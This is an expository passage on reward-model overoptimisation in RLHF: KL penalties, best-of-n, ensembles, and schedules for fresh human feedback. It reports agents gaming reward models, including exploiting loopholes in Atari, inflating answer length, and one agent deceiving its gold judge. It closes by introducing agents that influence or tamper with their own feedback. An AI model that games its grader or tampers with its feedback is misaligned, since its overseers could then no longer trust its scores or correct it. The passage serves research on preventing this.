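Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the same family as the agent, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Developers can then train an agent briefly with each candidate reward model and have people compare the resulting agents. This test will favour reward models that improve the agent quickly. In Razin and colleagues' longer runs, the true reward levelled off earlier with the imperfect reward models and could start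 to fall, so a short test cannot show how long a reward model will remain safe to train on.

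## Training the agent without overusing the reward model

The harder an agent trains against a reward model, the sooner the reward model stops being useful. Every reward model overrates some outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including the overrated ones. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, which penalizes the agent for drifting from the starting model.

### The objective and the agent it implies

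Most RLHF training maximises the objective that DPO rearranges:

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here r(y) is again the reward, π the agent and π₀ the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the agent's own answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If an agent always gives the same answer, and the starting model gave that answer one time in a hundred, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The penalty weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

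In practice, the training code subtracts β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of each rollout. These deductions average out to the full penalty over many rollouts. (The bug that flipped the sign of OpenAI's reward in 2019 also flipped the sign of this penalty.) Some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

The best agent for this objective gives each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose the starting model pads its answer 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the padded answer 3 points above the plain one. With β = 1, the best agent pads 17% of its answers, and with β = 0.5 it pads 80%. The penalty limits how far the agent moves towards high scores whether or not those scores are right, so the figures would be the same if padding did improve the answer.

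*Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses the same formula outside language models, as the target for image generators that draw a picture in one step. These generators do not provide the probability of a picture, so the paper estimates the pull towards the starting model by comparing samples from the two models.

### Picking the best of n samples

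A developer can also use a reward model without training the agent. In best-of-n sampling, the starting model writes n answers to a prompt, and software returns the one with the highest reward-model score.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Rank all the starting model's possible answers by score, and let u run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n samples has density n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density. For the best of n samples, the average of log u is −1/n, so

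KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) treat the formula as an upper bound in *Helping or Herding?*. The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so at higher values each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. The developer also has to generate all n samples every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning takes more computation at the start, but the trained agent then needs only one sample per question.

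### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is hard to measure with human judges, because finding the point where true quality starts to fall takes a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a larger "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against these smaller models, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and plotted the predicted reward alongside the gold model's score, which served as the true reward.

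The predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true reward:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β, a fitted constant unrelated to the penalty weight, describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different forms on their data, which on its own would be weak support. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They think the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

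For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. The starting model's average reward is set to zero.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 nat | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 148 | 4 nats | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 nats | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 nats | 4 | 0 |

In this example, picking the highest-scoring of 22,000 answers gives no better result than picking the highest-scoring of six, although the reward model's score is much higher.

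Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of n. A KL limit that works for one method therefore doesn't carry over to the other. The two methods are more similar when the true reward is plotted against the predicted reward, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak in true reward.

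### What a bigger reward model or more data buys

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward peaked higher and declined more slowly with larger reward models, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with reward model size. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons was substantially better. A larger agent started with a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

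Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error alone would slow progress without causing a decline. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise each follow a bell curve. The true reward then rises more slowly than the predicted reward but never falls. If the true reward and the noise vary equally, half of any increase in predicted reward is real.

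The pattern also appears with newer models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones generally delayed the decline and raised the peak, but every agent trained with one of these judges was gaming it by the end of training.

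Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to agents trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in RLHF, direct methods and best-of-n selection.

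Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence, σ the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. The average improvement over the starting model is then at most

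σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The formula is based on the fact that the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In the simplified model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the agent can do no better than the best of these. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify moving only about 2.3 nats further. The highest achievable improvement grows roughly as √(log M), so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

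Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The experiment clearly shows that returns to data diminish quickly, but it barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The theory treats each answer's quality as independent of the others', whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training an agent.

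### When a KL penalty fails

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping early. Agents at the same KL divergence had the same true reward with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the agent gamed the judge at every weight.

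A heavy enough penalty can prevent overoptimisation, but it can also make the agent perform worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it with a single reward model, and this noticeably reduced the final true reward. The penalty can also undo improvements. In a controlled experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was making gamed answers rarer among those the grader accepted. A penalty with a weight of 0.3 pulled the agent back towards the starting model's mix of answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

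*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose some worthless answers get a score of t. If the agent gives one of them with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the starting model, its average reward rises by about 10. The KL penalty depends on how likely the starting model was to give such an answer, which in this example is 1/t³ with a heavy tail and e^(−t) with a light one.

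| Score t | How often the agent gives the answer | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the agent can get a huge reward with almost no KL penalty while its true quality stays the same. If the errors have a light tail, a reward that large brings a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the best agent's true quality rise without limit when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed with no upper limit.

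They then examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for texts with unusually high scores also found no way to game one of them without a large KL divergence from the original model. Using the best such text 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.03. These results are reassuring about extreme scores, but in practice a reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of real quality, because a feature such as length can be linked to both.

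*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large training runs on reasoning tasks that succeeded without the penalty, and argues that limiting the agent's movement does not repair a faulty reward. Those runs are weak evidence for dropping the penalty with a learned reward model, because at least some of them used rule-based rewards.

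*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a different restriction, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the agent's weights barely change the reward. The reward model tends to be more accurate there. This method gave better results than a KL penalty in several tasks, including RLHF with GPT as the judge. Periodically resetting the model that the KL penalty compares the agent with also led to regions where the reward model was more accurate.

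### Capping the reward

Capping each output's score removes the heavy tail, since no answer can score 1,000 points if the maximum is 10. The cap has to apply to individual scores. If developers cap the average reward instead, a few extreme outputs can still account for nearly all of it, and the agent can avoid the KL penalty by leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

Capping individual scores doesn't prevent ordinary reward gaming. The judges in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments could give no more than 9 points. Most agents trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually averaged close to that maximum, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A cap limits the reward for any one overrated answer, but the agent can still give many of them. A low cap can also slow learning by giving good and excellent answers the same score.

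### Ensembles and their shared mistakes

An ensemble can help when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models all give a sound answer 2.5 points. Four of them give a flawed answer 2 points, and the fifth gives it 7. The flawed answer wins on the average, 3 to 2.5, but loses on the lowest score, 2 to 2.5. It also loses if developers subtract half the variance from the average, because its variance is 4 and its score drops to 3 − 2 = 1, while the sound answer stays at 2.5. These methods need the five models to use a common zero point for each prompt, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the scores centred near zero.

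Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models with a gold model and reversed 25% of the labels. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but they still saw it when they averaged the scores. Preventing it in reinforcement learning also required a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed.

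Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models from different random starts and made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. In best-of-n summarisation, summaries chosen with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models built from one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built from five pretrained models raised it to 90%.

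The agents still found mistakes that all five members of the ensemble shared. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Far from the training data, all the members can be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement doesn't prove that a score is right.

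An ensemble of different reward models also needs extra memory and computing, an objection raised in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). *UMM-RM* (2025) describes lighter versions, such as several scoring layers on one shared model or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. But versions that share a pretrained model lose the kind of difference between models that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

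### Early stopping and the need for fresh judgements

Early stopping means saving the version of the agent from the point in training where true reward peaks. The predicted reward is still rising there, so developers need another measure to find it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained agents to write short stories and plan research, with a strong language model standing in for a human expert. Training against a weaker grader led to overoptimisation within a few hundred steps, and the point at which this happened could vary greatly between runs. In one version of their method, they paused every 50 steps and had the expert grade 100 new outputs. They checked this often because overoptimisation was hard to reverse. In that version, most of the expert's grading went into these checks and choosing between graders.

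Monitoring the agent with a second reward model is cheaper but can miss a decline in the agent's quality. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their agents with a larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons as the original, and with a general language model not trained on those comparisons. The general language model detected more reward gaming.

A stronger automated judge can also be misled. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained agents with judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores kept rising, as if overoptimisation had disappeared. But when the researchers read 100 outputs from one agent, they found that it consistently used a strategy that deceived the gold judge. The same agent also did very well on a public benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once agents could manipulate the reward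 model.

People therefore need to judge some of the current agent's outputs during training. If they compare 100 of its answers with those from an earlier checkpoint, the win rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so they can detect a collapse but not a slight decline.

Even if developers stopped training at the ideal point, the agent would only reach the best result that the reward model allows. A KL penalty, a cap or an ensemble can make better use of the existing comparisons, but none of them adds information about what people think of new behaviour. To go further safely, developers need new comparisons of the current agent's outputs, which they can also use to update the reward model.

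## Supplying human feedback throughout training

Fresh comparisons help because training makes a reward model's mistakes easier to see. Suppose one answer in a thousand from the starting model contains an invented citation, and the reward model overrates such answers. A first batch of 2,500 comparisons shows raters 5,000 answers, of which only about five have the fault. If training then raises the share to 30%, 100 new comparisons show raters about 60 examples, which gives the reward model a real chance to learn that people dislike them. If the developer never collects that second batch, nobody sees the change and training keeps reinforcing the fault.

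### What happens when the feedback stops

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether feedback is needed throughout training by collecting every comparison at the start. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips did not contain. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Neither careless raters nor a shortage of labels can explain these results, because a program with access to the true reward gave 5,000 labels for each Atari game, almost as many as the 5,500 in the ordinary version.

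In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze a reward model after a whole successful run, in which it had received new labels throughout, and trained a new agent on it from the start. Because the reward model was already trained, the new agent might have learned faster than the original agent. It did not do significantly better in any of the nine games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because it found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the game score collapsed. Timing was part of the problem. The predicted reward usually tracked the true reward well over 1,000 steps but less exactly over 25 steps, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

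Such loopholes did not last while labels kept arriving. Once an exploit became common, clips showing it came up for labelling and were judged worse than the alternatives. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward gaming only when the feedback had stopped. Even with live feedback, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. Continuing feedback therefore fixes loopholes only after the agent has found them.

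Feedback throughout training also can't correct the raters' own mistakes. When people labelled Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would have trained the same behaviour.

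### Continuous collection

If labels arrive throughout training, the developer has to decide how fast to collect them. A reward model needs many labels early, when it has learned almost nothing, and some later on, when the agent reaches new behaviour. In the 2017 games, raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was then roughly proportional to

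5 million / (T + 5 million).

At 5 million frames, the labelling rate is half its starting value, and at 50 million it is one eleventh (5/55). Adding up the rate over time gives a total number of labels by frame T that is proportional to log(1 + T/5 million), so collection slows but never stops.

Ibarz and colleagues used the same rule, counting T in agent steps, to spread 6,300 labels over 50 million steps after an initial 500. The rule gives these figures:

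| Steps of training | Rate compared with the start | Labels per million steps | Share of the 6,300 collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 525 | 0% |
| 5 million | 1/2 | 263 | 29% |
| 25 million | 1/6 | 88 | 75% |
| 50 million | 1/11 | 48 | 100% |

At their rate of 750 labels an hour, all 6,800 labels take about nine hours. But people labelled clips only about every six hours, or once per 1.2 million steps, so a full run lasted around ten days. By this rule, the first session after the initial batch requires about 565 labels, which take 45 minutes, and the last requires fewer than 60. A continuous schedule takes little of anyone's time, but someone has to be available for the whole run.

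Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight, while Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs. Discarding old labels helps the reward model keep up with changes in the agent's behaviour, but it also removes the evidence against early mistakes, which the agent may repeat.

For text, Ziegler and colleagues reduced the labelling rate linearly to zero over the course of training, so 75% of the labels collected during training came in by the halfway point. Training paused whenever labelling fell behind schedule, and the software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training, each time on all the labels collected so far.

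The benefit of continuous collection depended on the task. With 60,000 labels in each case, raters preferred the summaries of an agent trained with continuous collection to those of an agent whose labels all came from the starting model's outputs. The margin was 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The size of the advantage is uncertain because those raters tended to prefer copied sentences and results varied considerably between training runs. Continuous collection gave no advantage when the task was to continue a passage in a happy or vivid style, winning 50% and 52% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may need too little data for it to help.

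### Batched collection

Continuous collection also made the project harder to run. Labels were due back within about 30 minutes, so the reward model could train on a poor rater's work before Scale AI identified the rater. OpenAI reports that the researchers often noticed a drop in data quality only after a run had finished. Labelling, reward-model training and agent training ran at the same time, so a bug in one could break all three. The researchers often had to switch back to a fixed dataset to find the bug.

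They recommended working in batches instead. The developer collects comparisons of the current agent's outputs, checks them, trains the reward model, freezes it, trains the agent, and then collects the next batch from the new agent. This gives the developer time to send bad work back and test each part alone. However, every round repeats the frozen-reward experiment on a small scale, so it has to end before the agent changes enough to find a serious loophole.

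In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new human comparisons and retrained their models roughly every week. Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where there were few examples, so the researchers had raters compare answers from the best current agent, which tended to score high. They added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and new agents, instead of continuing from the previous agent. Since reinforcement learning makes an agent's answers less varied, they showed raters answers from several saved versions at once.

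The comparisons became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of early models' answers, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model helped select, and 67% on answers from the weekly agents. Lower accuracy on a new batch is partly a sign of progress, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

The agents from the weekly rounds did better than earlier ones, but they also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test in which they trained two agents on about 44,000 comparisons each. One learned only from comparisons of early models' answers, and the other from an equal mix of all three kinds of comparison. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second agent. Only a third of its data came from the weekly agents, so the test supports collecting comparisons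 of better answers in general, but the benefit of weekly updates is harder to isolate.

Meta used the same weekly schedule on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons and five successive versions trained with RLHF. The developers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it is never trained on the newest agent's outputs, so they collected comparisons from the latest version before training the next. They kept 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. They also had both the new version and the previous one answer prompts in the next round of labelling, so the raters' ordinary choices showed whether the new version was better without any extra labelling.

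Training in rounds can also make an agent lose skills. Meta's developers trained the third version of their model only on outputs from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by adding the best outputs of all earlier versions to the training data.

### Comparing the schedules directly

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried four schedules on the same model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma:

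- one batch of choices, all between answers from the starting model
- a new batch after every 25,600 choices, with the reward model and agent retrained from the beginning each time
- an update of both models after every 64 choices
- the same frequent updates, with software picking the pairs that would be most informative

The last three did much better than a single batch. The fourth did best, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched a single batch of 200,000.

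Earlier attempts at such frequent updates had collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small constant to the training signal for every answer. Without the constant, the signal is the predicted chance that people prefer the answer to another one, minus one half. If that chance is 60%, the better answer gets +0.1 and the worse one −0.1. Adding a constant of 0.01 changes these to +0.11 and −0.09. They also tried updating the agent directly on the choices, without a reward model, but this was only somewhat better than a single batch.

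In these experiments, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of people. It had learned from real human feedback, and it also judged the final results. It answered immediately, and its errors were random, so they did not include the shortcuts that real raters share. Making 20,000 choices in groups of 64 takes 313 updates. If each update had to wait half an hour for people, as in OpenAI's project, the waiting alone would take six and a half days. The paper also predicts that a million choices collected with its method would work as well as a billion collected in one batch. That prediction extends the single-batch curve to 5,000 times as much data as the researchers had, so the tenfold saving deserves much more confidence than the thousandfold one.

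### Train, stop, ask an expert, resume

Comparisons are easier to collect than an expert's careful opinion. Ye and Benton studied tasks where an expert can judge the agent's work well but has time for only a small part of it. Their general plan is to train the agent against a weaker grader and stop when overoptimisation sets in. They then collect written feedback from the expert on the agent's latest outputs, use it to improve the grader, and resume training.

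They tried this on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each. Each grader started as a copy of the agent. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each output and gave it a score out of 100.

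To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton also trained each agent directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured every other method by the share of that gain it achieved, so a method that recovers 80% of the gain on stories raises the average score by about 31 points.

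In the first group of methods, the expert's feedback changed only the grader's instructions. The stand-in expert's model wrote a rubric from ten graded examples. The researchers repeated this with different examples, kept the three rubrics that agreed best with the expert, and averaged their scores. After every 50 steps of training the agent, they had the expert score 100 outputs. When the expert's scores clearly fell, they wrote new rubrics from fresh outputs.

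In the second group, fine-tuning taught the grader to write the expert's critiques and scores itself. These graders were more resistant to overoptimisation, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for it to occur. In the smallest version for stories, the expert graded 3,000 outputs at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. The largest version used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more after every 800 steps.

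| Method | Task | Expert grades needed, compared with direct training | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader with no feedback | Stories | only for finding the best stopping point | 8% |
| Grader with no feedback | Research plans | only for finding the best stopping point | 39% |
| New rubrics | Stories | 50 times fewer | up to 35% |
| New rubrics | Research plans | 30 times fewer | up to 35% |
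| Fine-tuned grader | Stories | up to 20 times fewer | about 80% |
| Fine-tuned grader | Stories | 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Fine-tuned grader | Research plans | 10 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, mostly in the first round, but on research plans they did no better than the grader's original instructions. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks.

Ye and Benton also ran a new version of the frozen-reward test. They trained a new agent from scratch on each of the story graders from successive rounds of the largest version. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting model's, so a test on those outputs could not have shown which graders would stay accurate as training continued. After several hundred steps of training, the later graders agreed with the expert better. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain,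 but the first-round grader, which was trained only on the starting model's outputs, did not. The later graders were also trained on more examples in total, which may account for part of the difference.

A simple calculation shows why agreement on current outputs matters. Let E(y) be the expert's score for an output y, and A(y) the amount by which the grader's score for y exceeds the grader's average for that prompt. A small training step of size η changes the probability of y by about η × π(y) × A(y). The average expert score then changes by about

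η × average of E(y) × A(y),

where the average runs over the agent's own outputs. Because A averages zero, this is η times the covariance of the two sets of scores. If the grader and the expert tend to agree about which current outputs are better, training on the grader should raise the expert's score. In practice such estimates were too optimistic and usually predicted a rise even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suspect sudden failures, such as incoherent or overlong stories, which a calculation for small steps misses. They also needed around 1,000 expert grades to measure the agreement cleanly, so it is an expensive warning sign as well as an imperfect one.

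Even with these savings, a human expert would have a lot of work to do. A fiftyfold saving at about 3,000 grades implies that direct training on stories took roughly 150,000, so a twentyfold saving still means 7,500 critiques. At ten minutes each, these would take 1,250 hours and cost nearly $140,000 at $111 an hour, the average that Dagens PS reported for Mercor. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and a language model's opinions are probably more consistent than a person's and easier for another language model to learn. The results are good evidence for updating a grader on the current agent's outputs, but it is much less certain how much human time this saves.

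### Choosing which outputs people judge

In active selection, software chooses the outputs whose labels should teach the reward model most, with the aim of saving a great deal of human time. Most early results were disappointing. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates.

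Ye and Benton tried two rules for selecting examples. One picked the outputs whose grades varied most when the grader scored them ten times, and the other picked those where the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule brought the grader's grades closer to the expert's than random choice did. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more in quality than the selection rules did on average. But the prompts could hold only five to ten examples, so the result is weak evidence about choosing thousands of labels for fine-tuning.

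Asghari and colleagues had more success, and the way they measured uncertainty may be one reason. Their agent wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model had 100 small additional networks, each predicting which answer people would choose, and the software picked the pair of answers on which these predictions varied most. The variance distinguishes cases that have the same average. If half the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is right. If all of them predict 50%, the variance is zero. The reward model then predicts that people are evenly split, so one more label would add little.

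In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Two samples from a language model often have the same meaning, so avoiding such pairs probably saves more human feedback in text than in video games.

But choosing pairs on which the networks disagree misses the mistakes they all share, so people must give feedback on random samples and high-scoring outputs too. Measuring how well the agent performs also requires random samples, since unusually difficult pairs do not represent its normal behaviour.

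The agent's newest outputs are a good place for people to look for the reward model's mistakes, because training can steer the agent towards outputs that the reward model handles badly. Wang and colleagues, whose SAVE method updates the reward model without new human labels, prove that under certain conditions a training step that raises the agent's reward also moves it towards such outputs. One of those conditions is that training exposes the reward model's errors, so the proof assumes much of its conclusion, but the frozen-reward experiments suggest that the condition often holds.

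### Getting more from each judgement

A comparison carries at most one bit of information, but a written critique can also explain what was wrong. In Ye and Benton's story task, a grader that learned only to predict the expert's scores, from as many examples as the largest version used, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps after every update. Graders that learned to write critiques lasted much longer before this happened. They did equally well when the researchers used only the expert's comments, without its scores, which is convenient because people often find it easier to explain a fault than to score it. The grader that predicted only scores also gave its number without reasoning first, so the comments may not explain the whole difference.

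Demonstrations can also save human time when people can do the task. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player, then used comparisons to improve it. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress because the agent never reached anything good for raters to prefer. The researchers could also generate labels automatically by assuming that a clip of the expert was better than a clip of the agent from when it had only learned to imitate. These labels helped in the games that need the most exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the recordings were poor and never showed the best strategy.

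### Help with judging

All these methods assume that a person can tell good work from bad. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, is for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People first use ordinary reward modelling to train agents on tasks they can judge alone. Those agents then help people judge a harder task, and people use these judgements to train a more capable agent, which can help with a still harder task. Someone training an agent to write novels, for example, could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how each character develops. The person would still decide which of two novels is better, but would not have to read every page.

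The plan depends on being able to split the judging of a task into parts that are each easier than the task itself. That seems reasonable for judging a novel's grammar and plot, but less so for judging whether the novel is any good. Errors can also build up from level to level. If the help misleads people 5% of the time at each of three levels, and the errors are independent, about 14% of the final judgements rest on at least one error. Assistants trained on similar data would also tend to make the same errors, which would make those errors harder for people to notice.

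An AI assistant that offers raters a verdict may replace their judgement with its own, since the raters in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment adopted many of a language model's suggestions. It is safer for the assistant to offer evidence that the person can check, such as a failed test or the page where a character's name changes. Asghari and colleagues suggest having people check an AI-written reason for preferring one answer, and mention debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides for a human judge. If the assistant is closely related to the agent being trained, the agent could also sway its own later feedback.

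### Budgeting the feedback

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons. The plan below adapts the practices of the projects above, though the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. It works equally well if the budget is measured in hours of expert time.

1. Reserve the checks first. Four checks of 300 comparisons use 1,200 of the total. Each compares the current agent with the previous round's, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. These comparisons can join the training data afterwards, as Ziegler and colleagues' did.

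2. Spend 2,500 on the starting model's outputs. Christiano and colleagues spent a quarter of their robot labels before training began, though less than a tenth for the games. A very weak first reward model can teach the agent bad habits that are hard to undo.

3. Use the first round to find out how long a round can last. Split its check into three of 100 comparisons, spaced through the round, and stop when people no longer prefer the newer version. Make later rounds clearly shorter than this, because the turning point can vary greatly from run to run.

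4. Let the later batches shrink, for example to 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 800. If a check goes badly, go back to an earlier version of the agent before resuming, or start again from the original model with the updated reward model.

5. Draw most of each batch at random from the current agent. Add some outputs from older versions, some pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, and some of the highest-scoring outputs, where a shared mistake is most likely to show.

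6. Test the old reward model on each new batch before training on it, and have several people judge about 5% of the pairs. If accuracy and human agreement fall together, the answers have probably become harder to tell apart. If only accuracy falls, the reward model has lost track of the agent and the next round should be shorter.

7. Hold back the last 1,000 until training is nearly finished. A loophole that appears in the final round needs new labels as much as one that appears in the first, and by then the rest of the money has gone.

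## Keeping the agent from influencing its own feedback

Collecting new human judgements during training lets developers correct the reward model, but it also gives the agent a chance to influence the judges or alter the records of their judgements. If the reward model learns from the agent's users, anything the agent does to those users can change the reward model.

### Gaming the grader and tampering with it

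A cleaning robot that sweeps the plates out of the camera's view is gaming its reward. The camera and the scoring code work as designed, but a bad result scores highly. Taping a photograph of a clean table over the lens would instead be tampering, because it stops the camera from recording the real table.

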